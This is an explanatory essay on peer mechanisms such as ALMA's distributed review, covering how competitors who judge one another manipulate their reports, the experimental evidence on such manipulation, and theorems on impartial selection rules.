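# Preventing manipulation when competitors judge one another: impartial mechanisms, audits and rewards for truthful reports

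## When the competitors are also the judges

In a peer mechanism, the competitors for a prize also provide the reports that decide who receives it. The prize can be a research grant, a course grade, a promotion, a loan, time on a telescope or aid for a poor household. A report is whatever a participant submits about the others. The name comes from *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022), which surveys work by economists and computer scientists under headings such as peer selection, peer grading and community-based targeting. Peer mechanisms are part of mechanism design, the study of how to write rules for people who will act in their own interest. Participants often know more about one another than an outside judge does, but each may gain by manipulation, which means giving a report that differs from what they believe in order to change the outcome in their favour.

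One of the largest working examples is ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile. Until 2019, panels of invited scientists ranked the proposals for observing time. Each panelist read about 100 proposals, and the last full round took 158 reviewers. Since 2021, ALMA has asked the teams submitting proposals to supply the reviewers. Each reviewer ranks a set of ten rival proposals from best to worst, and ALMA disqualifies a team's own proposal if its reviewer does not submit the ranking. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) reports that 1,106 reviewers ranked 1,595 proposals in 2025. Teams request more than seven times the observing time available, so a small change in rank can decide whether a project goes ahead.

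Research funders have begun to copy the arrangement. UKRI, Britain's public research funder, is trying it on a call for proposals in sustainable AI technologies, where each applicant team reviews six to ten others. Its rules for applicants, *Distributed Peer Review* (2026), acknowledge a common worry that applicants "may give tactically lower scores" to improve their own position. The large machine-learning conferences have adopted the arrangement only in part. According to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026), several of them ask for one author of each submission to serve as a reviewer, but some accept only authors with a qualifying record, and the organisers recruit other reviewers to cover the rest.

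The appeal of letting competitors judge one another is mostly practical, because the supply of judges grows with the number of candidates. *A year in metascience* (UK Metascience Unit, 2025) reports that in an earlier British trial, letting applicants review each other cut about three months from the process, making it 53 to 65 per cent faster than a typical call. It also made many reviews per application feasible. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the consistency of the scores rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. In poverty relief, the argument for using peers depends more on their knowledge, since neighbours may be able to tell which household is in need when a distant agency cannot.

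### Neither an auction nor an ordinary election

In an auction, the textbook case of mechanism design, participants report about themselves. The seller wants to learn what a painting is worth to each bidder, and the bidder may have reason to understate it. In a peer mechanism, the designer already knows that each participant wants to win, but doesn't know what each participant thinks of the others. *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* (Holzman and Moulin, 2013) distinguishes a participant's selfish interest in the prize from their "disinterested opinion" about who should get it if they don't. The designer has to elicit that opinion without letting the selfish interest distort it.

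Voters in an ordinary election judge the candidates but are not candidates themselves. They may still vote tactically, and this is hard to prevent. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that if a deterministic voting rule can elect each of three or more candidates, then either some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting or a single voter dictates the result. The theorem assumes that voters may rank the candidates in any order. Peer mechanisms can avoid its conclusion because their designers can assume a much narrower set of preferences. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) gives a participant a utility of one for winning a place and zero for missing out, whoever else wins. Every judge in a peer mechanism has a conflict of interest, but the designer knows in advance that each judge wants to win a place, and this makes some of the remedies possible.

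### Three people and one prize

Olckers and Walsh illustrate the temptation with three participants, a, b and c. Each may nominate one or both of the others, or nobody. The most nominations win, and a fair draw settles any tie. Suppose that a thinks both b and c worthy, b thinks c worthy, and c thinks b worthy. (The published example has c nominating a from the start, which would already give c the prize outright; the tie it goes on to discuss needs c to nominate b.)

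If everyone is truthful, b and c have two nominations each and a has none, so b and c each win with probability one half. If c instead withholds its nomination of b, by nominating either a or nobody, b has one nomination, c still has two, and c wins for certain. The general reason, given by Holzman and Moulin, is that a vote changes rivals' scores, and so the voter's relative standing, without changing the voter's own score.

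But b can reason in the same way. If b and c both nominate nobody, each has one nomination, from a, and they are back to an even draw. The designer has then lost two of the three opinions the procedure was meant to collect. If both instead tell the other lie and nominate a, then a wins with two nominations, although nobody thought a worthy. Nominating nobody is the safer lie, because under this rule a nomination can only help somebody else.

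### What a lie is worth

Write V for the value of the prize to a participant, and Δ for the rise in the chance of winning that the best false report brings. A participant whose chance is p when truthful can expect pV from the truth and (p + Δ)V from the best lie. The gain from lying is the difference:

gain = (p + Δ)V − pV = ΔV

In the three-person example Δ is one half, so a prize worth 100 makes c's lie worth 50. Few real mechanisms give one reporter so much influence. An ALMA reviewer assigned one set of proposals ranks ten out of about 1,600, and each of those ten also receives nine other rankings. We can compare remedies using illustrative values of V = 100 and a smaller Δ of 0.05. A participant who would win with probability 0.20 by telling the truth and 0.25 by lying then gains 5 from the lie. When a report can affect the reporter's own chances, Δ will differ between participants and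 will be largest for those near the line between winning and losing.

The formula leaves out any discomfort at lying, and it is based on the assumption that participants care only about whether they win, not about who wins if they don't. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (2025) attributes this assumption to the entire literature on peer selection. It is a convenient simplification when strangers compete for telescope time, but it is doubtful when the competitors are neighbours seeking aid. The formula also applies only if the participant can find the best lie, which in the example meant knowing that b was the rival to hold back. How hard that is depends a good deal on what participants are required to report.

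### What participants report, and what they compete for

The simplest report is a nomination, which sorts peers into the worthy and the rest. A ranking puts them in order, and a grade gives each a number. Olckers and Walsh suggest matching the form to what participants know: people who can tell good from bad but cannot order the good ones should nominate, and only people with quite detailed knowledge should grade. Some models let each participant report on everybody. Others assign a small fixed number of peers, as ALMA and UKRI do, or let people report only on those they know through a social network. Alon and colleagues also treat links between websites as nominations for the top of the search results, and follows on Twitter as nominations for most popular user. They note that the actor Ashton Kutcher, who won a race to a million followers, could have improved his chances by following nobody.

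The best way to lie also depends on whether participants report grades or rankings. Suppose each participant grades a few peers and the average grade decides the final order. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020) observe in *Catch Me if I Can* that the best lie is then to give every peer the lowest grade, however good the liar's own work is. A ranking rules this out, because somebody has to come first, and moving one rival down moves another up. Stelmakh and colleagues studied a case with five participants, each ranking three others, in which one participant lies and the rest are truthful. No fixed way of reshuffling the true ranking beat honesty for every position the liar's own work might hold. To gain, a liar has to know roughly where their own work stands and which rivals are near it. Asking for rankings therefore makes Δ harder to obtain but does not reduce it to zero.

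Prizes also differ. A best-paper award has one winner, while a grant call has several, usually with prizes of equal worth. Other mechanisms produce a complete ranking, a grade for each participant, or shares of something divisible, as when business partners split a profit according to their reports on one another's contributions. These outcomes have no single "chance of winning", so ΔV stands for the value of the extra places, marks or money that the best lie brings.

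Of these, grades are the least troublesome. If a student's mark depends only on what classmates say about that student's work, and the student cares only about that mark, then the student gains nothing by marking others down. Grading on a curve restores the incentive, since lowering a classmate's mark improves one's own. A grant call with a fixed budget creates the same incentive because applicants compete for limited money.

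### Three remedies and the information they need

In their 2024 survey in *Artificial Intelligence*, Olckers and Walsh sort the ways of preventing manipulation into three approaches. Impartial mechanisms bring Δ to zero with rules under which no participant's report can change their own chance of winning. Audits leave Δ unchanged and try to detect and punish false reports, so that a lie that gains 5 carries an expected penalty greater than 5. Rewards pay participants for truthful reports, so that someone who lies to gain 5 gives up a larger payment. A designer can combine these approaches.

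The designer's options for preventing manipulation depend largely on what kind of information the participants hold. Olckers and Walsh distinguish three kinds. With subjective opinion, participants may disagree about who deserves the prize without anyone being wrong, as when they judge whom to follow on social media. With common information, all informed participants would give the same right answer, such as which household in a village is poorest, but the designer may be unable to check it. With ground truth, the designer can check the answer with some effort or expense, as an instructor can regrade a student's essay.

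People can have common information without each knowing all of it. One villager may know that a is poorer than b, another that b is poorer than c, and neither may know the full order. In *Friend-based Ranking*, Bloch and Olckers (2018) study a case in which people know only how they and their friends compare. They show that a planner can both learn everything the group knows and make truth each person's best report when the others are truthful if and only if every pair of friends has a friend in common. That friend can compare the two without being part of the comparison.

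Most audits and rewards fail when reports are subjective opinions, because there is nothing to check them against. A participant accused of marking down a rival can always answer that the low mark was an honest view. When participants have common information, the designer can compare their reports and reward agreement. If there is a ground truth, the designer can test a report directly. Even then, two truthful people who have each seen part of the evidence may disagree by honest mistake, and a designer who punishes every disagreement will punish some truthful people. An impartial rule does not check reports against a standard, so it can work with all three kinds of information.

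The mechanisms that Olckers and Walsh catalogue follow this pattern closely. Their classification has 47 entries, which divide as follows.

| Information assumed | Impartial | Audit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective opinion | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Common information | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Ground truth | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 37 | 5 | 5 |

The single reward scheme in the top row is hardly an exception, since it pays only for reports of a fact that two participants both observe. The totals are strikingly uneven. Olckers and Walsh conclude that most of the theory concerns impartial mechanisms and that audits and rewards have had much less attention. The totals show where researchers have worked, but they are not evidence that impartial rules do best in practice. Theorists have continued to study impartial mechanisms since then. For example, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection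 with Predictions*, examine how much better an impartial mechanism can do if the designer starts with a possibly wrong forecast of who will receive the most nominations.

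## How people manipulate when given the chance

In experiments with peer mechanisms, many people mark rivals down, but many others tell the truth, and most liars stop well short of the biggest possible lie. If participants cared only about winning, anyone who could gain from a false report at no risk would send the most damaging one available. Lying is hard to measure because a low mark may be an honest opinion or a mistake. Researchers need something to compare the report with, and how much they can conclude from a study depends mainly on how good that comparison is.

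### Reviewers with an answer key

Leibbrandt, Wang and Foo (2015; final version in *Management Science*, 2018), in *Gender Quotas, Competitions, and Peer Review*, came closest to ruling out honest error. They recruited 100 women and 100 men in Melbourne, formed groups of two women and two men, and gave everyone five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. Participants then marked the sheets of the other three members of their group, with the correct answers in front of them, and reported the scores. Each person's official score was one of the three reports about them, chosen at random. In the standard version, the two highest scorers in a group stood to earn $1 per correct answer and the other two nothing. The marked sheets stayed on the desks until everyone had left, so a false report carried no risk.

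A purely selfish reviewer would have given all three rivals a score of zero, but only 10% of the reports did so. Of all reports, 43.3% were below the true score, 45.3% were accurate and 11.3% were above it, and the average report understated the score by about 13%. Careless marking should produce errors in both directions, but reports below the true score were almost four times as common as reports above it, so carelessness cannot explain most of the low reports. Men understated scores by 23% on average and women by 4%.

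### Counts and opinions

Few real peer mechanisms have an independent assessment against which to check people's reports. In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) gave students the chance to lie about both a fact and an opinion. Their working paper covers 160 students; Olckers and Walsh list 224 for the version published in 2010. Groups of eight spent half an hour printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted every rival's envelopes and rated the quality of one of them, picked at random, from 0 to 1. Afterwards a postal worker with no stake in the result counted and rated all the envelopes. A person's adjusted output is the count multiplied by the quality rating.

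In one version, the student with the highest adjusted output won a $25 bonus, and the students' assessments of one another helped to decide the winner. They credited their rivals with 7.6 adjusted envelopes on average, about a fifth less than the postal worker's 9.6. They were more willing to mark down quality than to miscount. At equal output, they rated a rival's quality about 0.19 too low. They systematically undercounted only when the rival had produced more than they had, and Carpenter and colleagues estimate that they then took off roughly one envelope for a lead of four. Only nine of about 280 reports reduced a rival's count to zero. A low opinion of somebody's handwriting is much easier to defend than a badly wrong envelope count, which is easy to check.

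Each student rated a single envelope, while the postal worker saw them all, so some of the students' ratings would differ from the postal worker's by chance. But chance differences should not depend on how the students are paid. The main evidence of deliberate sabotage is that less than half of the students' counts were right when their reports decided the bonus, compared with nearly 80% when the experimenters paid a flat rate per envelope. Under the flat rate, the students were also slightly generous about one another's output.

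In a further version, the bonus was awarded without using the students' assessments, so nobody could gain by lying. The students still credited rivals with about one adjusted envelope fewer than the postal worker did, though the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.09). If it is real, almost half of the marking down in the full version came from the experience of competing rather than from calculation. Impartial mechanisms, which remove the gain from a false report, may not remove this kind of harshness.

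The prospect of sabotage also changed how hard people worked. Students finished 14.8 envelopes on average when only the supervisor's assessment counted, and 12.3 when their rivals' assessments counted too. Carpenter and colleagues attributed the drop to expectations, since only 60% of the second group expected their rivals to report their output correctly. But they asked about this after the counting, so the answers may partly reflect what the students had just done themselves. Leibbrandt and colleagues found a similar effect on people's willingness to compete. When the experimenters scored the answers, 59% of participants chose a tournament over a flat rate per answer, but only 46% did when rivals scored them.

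### Rivals and everyone else

Even when there is no correct answer, researchers can test whether people treat rivals differently from others. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, had 144 participants draw images on a computer and submit them to one of several exhibitions. One of the experimenters describes the rules in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*. Each reviewer scored three images from 0 to 10 without knowing who had drawn them, and high-scoring images went on display. In one condition, every displayed image earned a fixed reward. In the other, the successful artists split the reward, so a reviewer lost money when a rival at the same exhibition succeeded.

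In the art exhibition game run by Balietti and colleagues, reviewers gave lower scores to images competing for their own exhibition than to other images when winners shared the reward. When every winner received the full amount and the number of winners was unlimited, they scored both groups about the same. Tastes differ, so no single low score proves that a reviewer lied, but honest taste does not explain why reviewers were harsher on rivals only when the reward was shared. Competition also made the art more varied and innovative, so reviewers in the two conditions were judging different kinds of work. To account for this, the researchers collected 23,627 ratings from people outside the game. Reviewers under competition rejected more work, including more that the outsiders rated as good, and the work they accepted was no better on average.

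All three experiments took place in a laboratory, where only the participants' earnings were at stake. Huang, Shum and colleagues (2019), in *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment*, studied a Chinese professional service firm where promotions were at stake. Their data cover 153 employees from 2010 to 2014. (The sample size of 432 in Olckers and Walsh's survey matches the number of yearly self-assessment records, not the number of people.) Everyone rated everyone else in their department from 0 to 10. To qualify for promotion, an employee had to be in the top half of their own rank in the department and meet objective requirements such as attendance and project experience. An employee's only rivals among the raters were therefore colleagues of the same rank.

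Huang and colleagues found that raters of other ranks scored employees who met the objective requirements 0.165 points higher than those who did not, while raters of the same rank scored them 0.328 points lower. Most of this reversal came from generosity to unqualified colleagues. Compared with other raters, same-rank raters gave unqualified colleagues 0.436 points more and qualified colleagues only 0.057 points less. Huang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the reversal as sabotage of the strongest rivals, and suggest that the generosity may disguise the marking down.

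The evidence of deliberate manipulation is weaker here than in the laboratory. A selfish rater should mark down unqualified colleagues too, because they can still push the rater out of the top half. Sympathy for those who had not yet qualified, or an honest difference in what close colleagues see of each other's work, would produce much the same numbers. The distortion also had little effect on the overall scores, because rivals supplied few of the ratings. Those scores were almost identical to the averages from non-rivals alone (a correlation of 0.982). Stakes do seem to matter outside the laboratory, though. In a field experiment in India by Hussam, Rigol and Roth, which Olckers and Walsh describe, entrepreneurs' reports on one another became much less accurate when those reports could affect who received a business grant.

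### How a quota redirects sabotage

The rules of a contest determine who counts as a rival. In half of their groups, Leibbrandt and colleagues required at least one of the two winners to be a woman. A woman was then sure to win if she outscored the other woman in her group. Without this quota, reviewers understated women's scores slightly less than men's, but with it they understated women's scores by 25.1% and men's by 3.9%.

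Under the quota, male reviewers understated scores by 30% instead of 16%, but they treated men and women alike. Female reviewers understated the other woman's score by 14.4%, which fits self-interest. They also overstated men's scores by 9.9%, which does not fit self-interest because it can only hurt a woman who loses to the other woman and needs the second place. Leibbrandt and colleagues suggest that some women were helping men overcome the disadvantage the quota imposed. The design cannot confirm this because the experimenters observed only the reports, not the reasons for them.

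The paper attributes the severe sabotage of women to other women, but the make-up of the groups also contributed. Two men and one woman reviewed each woman, while one man and two women reviewed each man, and men were much harsher reviewers than women. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that about half of the gap between how women and men were treated would have appeared even if female reviewers had treated both sexes alike.

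### Why a good lie is hard to find

Participants in all of these studies gave scores, which are easier to exploit than rankings. Stelmakh and colleagues ran a ranking game with 55 students from a graduate course in artificial intelligence, mainly to collect examples of manipulation for testing a statistical method of detecting it. Each of the 20 positions had a different value from 1 to 20, which stood for the quality of a player's work. Players knew their own value and those of the four others they had to rank. The final order came from a Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking and adds them up. The experimenters told the students to manipulate. In the first four rounds, the students knew that their opponents were truthful computer players, and in the fifth they played one another.

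Suppose a player with value 10 has to rank players with values 16, 12, 7 and 2. The truthful ranking is 16, 12, 7, 2. Many students reversed it, to 2, 7, 12, 16. This wastes the bottom place on a player who is probably too far ahead to beat, while the closest rival, with value 12, comes third. A better lie ranks the players from furthest to nearest in value, giving 2, 16, 7, 12.

Reversing the true ranking is even worse for a player near the bottom. A player with value 3 who sees 18, 12, 5 and 2 would give the top two places to 2 and 5, the only players close enough to compete with. The truthful ranking already puts these two last. Averaged over all positions, reversal gained nothing compared with telling the truth. Putting the nearest rivals last had an expected gain at every position when the others were truthful. Olckers and Walsh call this the optimal manipulation, but Stelmakh and colleagues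 show only that it beats the truth, not that it beats every other lie.

The students learned quickly. The table shows the percentage who used each strategy, excluding those whose strategy Stelmakh and colleagues could not identify (between 4 and 7 students in each of the first four rounds, and 18 in the fifth).

| Strategy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
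| Reverse the true order | 50 | 33 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Put the nearest rivals last | 37 | 53 | 93 | 96 | 78 |
| Counter those who put the nearest last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Other | 13 | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

### Does complexity protect a mechanism?

Olckers and Walsh suggest that designers could exploit this difficulty, since people who cannot work out the best lie may prefer to tell the truth. The ranking game offers little evidence that this defence would last, because most students soon learned to manipulate successfully. They were told after each of the first four rounds whether their ranking had helped them, and after the second they also received a hint about how the game worked. The share using the successful strategy rose from 37% in the first round to 53% in the second, with feedback alone, and to 93% in the third, after the hint. The experiment does not separate the hint's effect on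 the second increase from that of further practice.

Real participants would usually learn more slowly. An applicant for telescope time doesn't know the exact quality of rival proposals, competes perhaps once a year and never finds out what a different ranking would have achieved. Uncertainty about other people's behaviour also makes it harder to work out how to manipulate. When the students played one another in the fifth round, most kept using a strategy designed for truthful opponents, and many had no clear idea what to do. But "put your closest rivals last" is simple advice, and one applicant who works it out can pass it on to everyone else.

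The game also doesn't test the main assumption behind the suggestion, that confused people will report honestly, because the experimenters told the students to manipulate. If confused people lie badly instead, complexity protects nobody, because a reversed ranking gives the designer the opposite of what its author believes, even though it doesn't benefit the author on average. In the adding-up experiment, by contrast, the best lie was obvious and nobody could detect it, yet 45% of the reports were still accurate.

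## What impartiality guarantees and what it rules out

With an impartial mechanism, the designer does not have to guess how well people lie or how many of them would rather be honest, because no report can change its author's own chance of winning. To state this exactly, write r_i for participant i's report, r_−i for everybody else's reports, and p_i for i's chance of winning the prize. The mechanism is impartial if

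p_i(r_i, r_−i) = p_i(r′_i, r_−i)

for every participant i, every two reports r_i and r′_i that i could submit, and every possible set of reports from the others. If two sets of reports differ only in what i submitted, i's chance of winning is the same in both. A deterministic rule uses no lottery, so each chance is either 0 or 1, and i either wins in both cases or loses in both.

An ordinary vote fails this test no matter how the designer breaks ties. Suppose a nominates b, b nominates c and c nominates a, and the tie-breaking order favours a. If a nominates c instead, c has two nominations and a loses. So a's report affects whether a wins, and if a thinks c is the best candidate, a gains by naming b.

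Impartiality restricts only how a participant's report affects their own result. A participant may still decide which of the others wins. Theorists call this power over others "bossiness" and usually treat it as a fault, but Holzman and Moulin consider it desirable here. If reports couldn't affect other participants' results either, they would have no effect at all.

### When impartial and strategyproof mean the same

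A mechanism is strategyproof if truthful reporting is never worse for the reporter, whatever the others report. When people care only about their own chance of winning, this is equivalent to impartiality. If a mechanism is impartial, all of i's reports give i the same chance, so the truthful one is never worse. Conversely, if a mechanism is strategyproof, then for any two reports r and r′, r gives i at least as good a chance as r′ when i believes r, and r′ gives at least as good a chance as r when i believes r′. Since the chance depends only on the report, not on what i believes, the two chances must be equal.

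When people also care who else wins, a rule can be strategyproof without being impartial, or impartial without being strategyproof. Alon and colleagues consider participants who get a utility of 1 from winning and β from the success of each person they truly support. If β is at least 1, choosing the people with the most support, with a fixed order for breaking ties, is strategyproof, because nobody gains by taking a place from someone they support. That rule is not impartial, since people can still change their own result, even though they have no reason to. An impartial rule can fail to be strategyproof because someone who cannot affect their own chances may still lie to help a friend win.

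### No reason to lie, but no reason to be truthful

The main weakness of impartial mechanisms follows from their definition. Under an impartial rule, a participant's report does not affect their own chance of winning. This removes a reason to lie, but a participant who cares only about winning still has no reason to tell the truth.

Carelessness is another problem, because forming an honest judgement takes effort. A hasty report gives the same chance of winning with less work, so a purely selfish participant would prefer it. If ALMA used an impartial rule, a reviewer could avoid disqualification by ranking the ten proposals at random.

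Holzman and Moulin acknowledge this indifference, writing that "every strategy of every player is dominant", and conclude that they can ignore incentives and study how well a rule combines opinions. Olckers and Walsh are more cautious. Under an impartial rule, nobody can gain by changing their own report alone, so every set of reports is an equilibrium, including one in which everybody nominates the weakest candidate they can.

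The usual reply is to assume that people slightly prefer honesty when their report cannot affect their own chances. Olckers and Walsh trace this assumption to models such as that of Amorós and co-authors (2002). It is much weaker than assuming that people would be honest in an ordinary vote. If a lie would gain someone 5 in an ordinary vote, they are tempted to lie unless their discomfort at lying is worth at least 5 to them. Under an impartial rule, lying cannot improve their own chances, so any discomfort at all is enough to keep them honest. The envelope experiment gives the assumption some support, since most of the students' counts were right when the experimenters paid a flat rate.

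But the preference for honesty has to be stronger than any remaining motive. In *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, participants who cannot change their own chance of winning still try to help friends and block enemies, regardless of merit. Olckers and Walsh report that nepotism is common in practice, and the envelope experiment found signs that participants judged rivals harshly even when they gained nothing by it. Honesty also doesn't make people careful, since an honest reviewer who has skimmed a proposal will truthfully report a poorly informed opinion. The reply is therefore most convincing when participants already know the answer and have no ties to the candidates. Otherwise, the designer may need to add a small payment for accuracy, which only has to outweigh these lesser motives, not the prize.

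### Why no fixed share of the best support is safe

Impartiality can force a rule to choose the wrong person even if everyone reports truthfully. Alon and colleagues measure a rule's performance by dividing the expected support for those it selects by the support for the best possible choice, in the worst case. (Their approximation ratio is the inverse of this share, so a share of zero appears in their paper as an infinite ratio.) They prove that no deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a share above zero when participants may nominate any number of peers, including none, and the rule must fill a fixed number of places.

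An impartial rule that always awards a single prize must sometimes give it to someone with no nominations, even when someone else has one. To see why, suppose there are only two people, a and b, who nominate each other, and a wins. If b then withdraws the nomination of a, b must still lose, because b's report cannot affect b's own result. So a wins again, even though b now has the only nomination. The problem remains if there are more people and all of them except a and b abstain, because if the rule gives the prize to one of the others, that winner has no nominations either.

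In this example the rule misses the best candidate by only one nomination, but a ratio makes a one-vote difference look as bad as possible when only one vote is cast. The theorem describes the worst case and does not show that impartial rules usually choose badly.

The result holds even when there are prizes for everyone but one. Suppose three people compete for two prizes, and let c be the person who misses out when nobody nominates anybody. Suppose also that a and b may each nominate c or abstain, and that c always abstains. Only c can then receive nominations, so a rule that guarantees any positive share of the best support must select c whenever c has a nomination.

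| Who nominates c | Who must win | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | a and b | c is the one who misses out |
| Only a | a and c | a won when abstaining, so a still wins |
| Only b | b and c | b won when abstaining, so b still wins |
| Both | c, but neither a nor b | each lost when only the other nominated c, so each still loses |

The last row leaves one prize that nobody can take, although the rule must award both.

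Alon and colleagues extend this to any number of people, n, and any number of prizes, k, smaller than n, by counting wins. Let c again be a person who misses out when nobody nominates anybody, and let each of the other n − 1 people either nominate c or abstain. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible sets of reports, and c must win in all but one of them, which is an odd number. Each other person has an even number of wins, because changing only their own report never changes whether they win, so their wins come in pairs. The total number of wins is therefore odd. This is a contradiction, because the rule awards k prizes for each set of reports, and k × 2ⁿ⁻¹ is even.

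Alon and colleagues compare the case of one loser to a variation on the television show *Survivor*. Each member of a tribe may vote for one person they trust, or for nobody, and one member has to leave. No deterministic rule can both remove the temptation to lie and guarantee that a member who received all the votes cast will stay.

### If everyone must nominate someone

These proofs depend on people being able to abstain. Holzman and Moulin study the case where each participant must nominate exactly one other person and the rule must award a single prize. They prove that no deterministic impartial rule can then meet two modest requirements at once. Positive unanimity requires that a person whom everybody else nominates wins, and negative unanimity requires that a person whom nobody nominates does not.

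With three people, positive unanimity alone is enough to contradict impartiality. Suppose again that a nominates b, b nominates c and c nominates a. If a wins, a can switch from b to c, who then has everybody else's support. Positive unanimity now requires c to win, but impartiality requires that a still win. The same contradiction arises if b or c wins.

With four people, the proof takes a few more steps. Suppose some rule were impartial and satisfied both unanimity requirements. If the designer shuffled the participants' names at random before applying it, the resulting rule would still meet all three requirements and would also treat everyone alike. We can then work out each person's chance of winning in four situations.

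| a, b, c and d nominate, in that order | a's chance | b's chance | c's chance | d's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, d, a | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| c, c, a, a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| c, c, d, a | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| c, c, d, c | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |

In the first row, the nominations form a circle, so everyone has the same chance, 1/4. In the second, b and d have no nominations and cannot win, while a and c are in identical positions, so each has a chance of 1/2. The third row differs from the first only in a's nomination, so a's chance is still 1/4. It differs from the second only in c's nomination, so c's chance is still 1/2. Nobody nominates b, so d has the remaining 1/4. In the last row, only d's nomination has changed, to c, so d's chance is still 1/4. Everybody else now nominates c, so positive unanimity requires c to win with certainty, but c's chance is only 3/4.

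Holzman and Moulin prove that, with n people, a lottery can give a unanimous nominee at most an (n − 1)/n chance of winning. The theorem therefore still applies to lotteries, but the failure can be small. With 100 people, a unanimous nominee can win 99% of the time.

With four or more people, an impartial deterministic rule can guarantee that a unanimous nominee wins or that nobody wins without a nomination, but not both. In one of Holzman and Moulin's examples, the designer names a default winner in advance and ignores that person's vote. Anyone else with a majority of the remaining votes wins, and otherwise the default winner does. A unanimous nominee always wins, but the default winner can win with no nominations. In another example, one participant's nomination decides who the default winner is, and the rule ignores the default winner's vote when checking whether somebody else has a majority.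 The winner always has at least one nomination, but the participant who chooses the default can never win, even if everyone else nominates them.

The theorem implies that a deterministic, impartial rule must sometimes give the prize to somebody nobody nominated, if every participant has some possibility of winning and an extra nomination never turns a winner into a loser. Designers can do better, however, by using a lottery or allowing more than one winner. Fischer and Klimm, in *Optimal Impartial Selection*, construct a lottery whose winner has, on average, at least half the support of the most popular candidate, which is the best possible guarantee for a single prize when people may abstain. Tamura and Ohseto (2014), in *Impartial nomination correspondences*, satisfy both unanimity requirements by allowing more than one winner.

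### The trouble with anonymous ballots

Impartiality also conflicts with counting unsigned ballots. Holzman and Moulin prove that if a deterministic impartial rule uses only the number of nominations each person receives, it must give the prize to the same person however people vote.

To see why, suppose one nomination moves from one of k's rivals to another, while k's total stays the same. We cannot tell from the totals whose ballot changed, and it could have been k's. (Holzman and Moulin deal separately with the few totals for which it could not.) Impartiality then implies that k's result stays the same, so whether k wins can depend only on k's own total. Now suppose a wins when everyone has exactly one nomination. Then a must win whenever a has exactly one nomination. If b won with some other set of totals, we could find totals that give a one nomination and b the same number as in b's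 win. Both would then have to win, which is impossible because there is only one prize.

A designer who wants a deterministic impartial rule therefore needs to know who cast each vote, even if nobody else does. Participants who fear retaliation then have to trust the designer to keep their reports secret.

A lottery can work without this information. Under uniform random dictatorship, the designer draws one ballot uniformly at random and gives the prize to the person nominated on it. The rule is impartial because i's ballot cannot affect whether i wins. If the designer draws it, i loses regardless of whom i nominated, because nobody may nominate themselves, and if the designer draws another ballot, i's is not used. A person with s nominations out of n wins with probability s/n.

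Mackenzie's *Symmetry and impartial lotteries* (2015) was the first paper to characterize random dictatorship by its properties. As Olckers and Walsh state the result, random dictatorship is the only impartial rule that treats ballots anonymously and never chooses somebody without a nomination. Other rules become possible if participants must be treated alike but ballots need not be anonymous. Holzman and Moulin describe one such impartial rule for five people, which also never chooses somebody without a nomination. If two people nominate each other and the other three nominate one another in a circle, each of the pair wins with probability 3/10 and each of the three with probability 2/15. Random dictatorship would give all five a chance of 1/5, since each has one nomination.

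Anonymity can lead to a winner with few nominations when opinion is divided. Suppose that, out of 100 people, ten nominate the same candidate and the other 90 each nominate somebody different. The leading candidate wins only 10% of the time, and the winner has 1.9 nominations on average, less than a fifth of the leader's ten.

### Requiring honesty only when others are honest

Strategyproofness requires truth to be a best report even when everyone else is lying. Some designers settle for a weaker requirement, ex post incentive compatibility, which means that nobody can gain by lying if all the others tell the truth. It is most useful when participants have common information, because the others' truthful reports may already establish where a participant belongs.

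Olckers and Walsh give an example with three people whose true order is a, b, c. If a and c both report truthfully, the designer can use their reports to put b second whatever b says. To make this work for any true order, all three should rank everyone, including themselves. The designer then has three opinions about each pair and can follow the majority. No single liar can change the final order, and when everyone is truthful the designer learns the full order.

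The method would fail if it left out people's views of themselves. In the example, a would report that b is above c, and c would report that a is above b. If b then falsely put c above a, the three reports would form a circle. A lie by a or c could produce the same circle under a different true order, and in each case the liar would truly be second. Whoever the designer puts first when the reports form this circle could therefore gain by lying when they are truly second.

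The method is not strategyproof even when it uses all three opinions about each pair. If c lies about whether a or b is better, a and c disagree, and b's report determines which of the two ranks higher. Bloch and Olckers prove that no strategyproof rule could always recover the true order of three people who all know one another, so they use the weaker requirement. Ignoring a lone dissenter is one part of their method for larger social networks.

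They require every pair of friends to have a friend in common because two friends could otherwise make conflicting claims that nobody else can check. Suppose that i and j are the two lowest in the group, that only they can compare themselves with each other, and that each claims to be above the other. Whichever of them is truly last must stay last, or lying would have helped that person. But the designer sees the same two claims in either case and cannot put both people last. The problem goes away if a third person knows them both, or if the designer is free to give both the worst result.

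Under the weaker requirement, b still neither gains nor loses by lying when everyone else is truthful, so the designer has to hope that people prefer honesty. There is also a risk that all three people report the same wrong order. None of them could then correct it alone, because the designer would ignore the one who told the truth.

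## Impartial ways to choose one winner

No deterministic impartial rule can guarantee a winner with a fixed share of the most popular candidate's support, but some lotteries can on average. The simplest lottery ignores the nominations and gives each of the n participants a 1/n chance, so the winner may have, on average, only 1/n of the most popular candidate's support. A better lottery has to use the nominations without letting anyone affect their own chances. Most of the mechanisms below do this by counting a participant's nominations only when that participant can no longer win.

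### Two groups and a coin toss

Alon and colleagues proposed a lottery whose guarantee does not shrink as the number of participants grows. It is a partition mechanism, which means that it splits the participants into groups and lets only outsiders judge each group. For a single prize, the designer takes four steps:

1. Toss a fair coin for each participant to place them in one of two groups.
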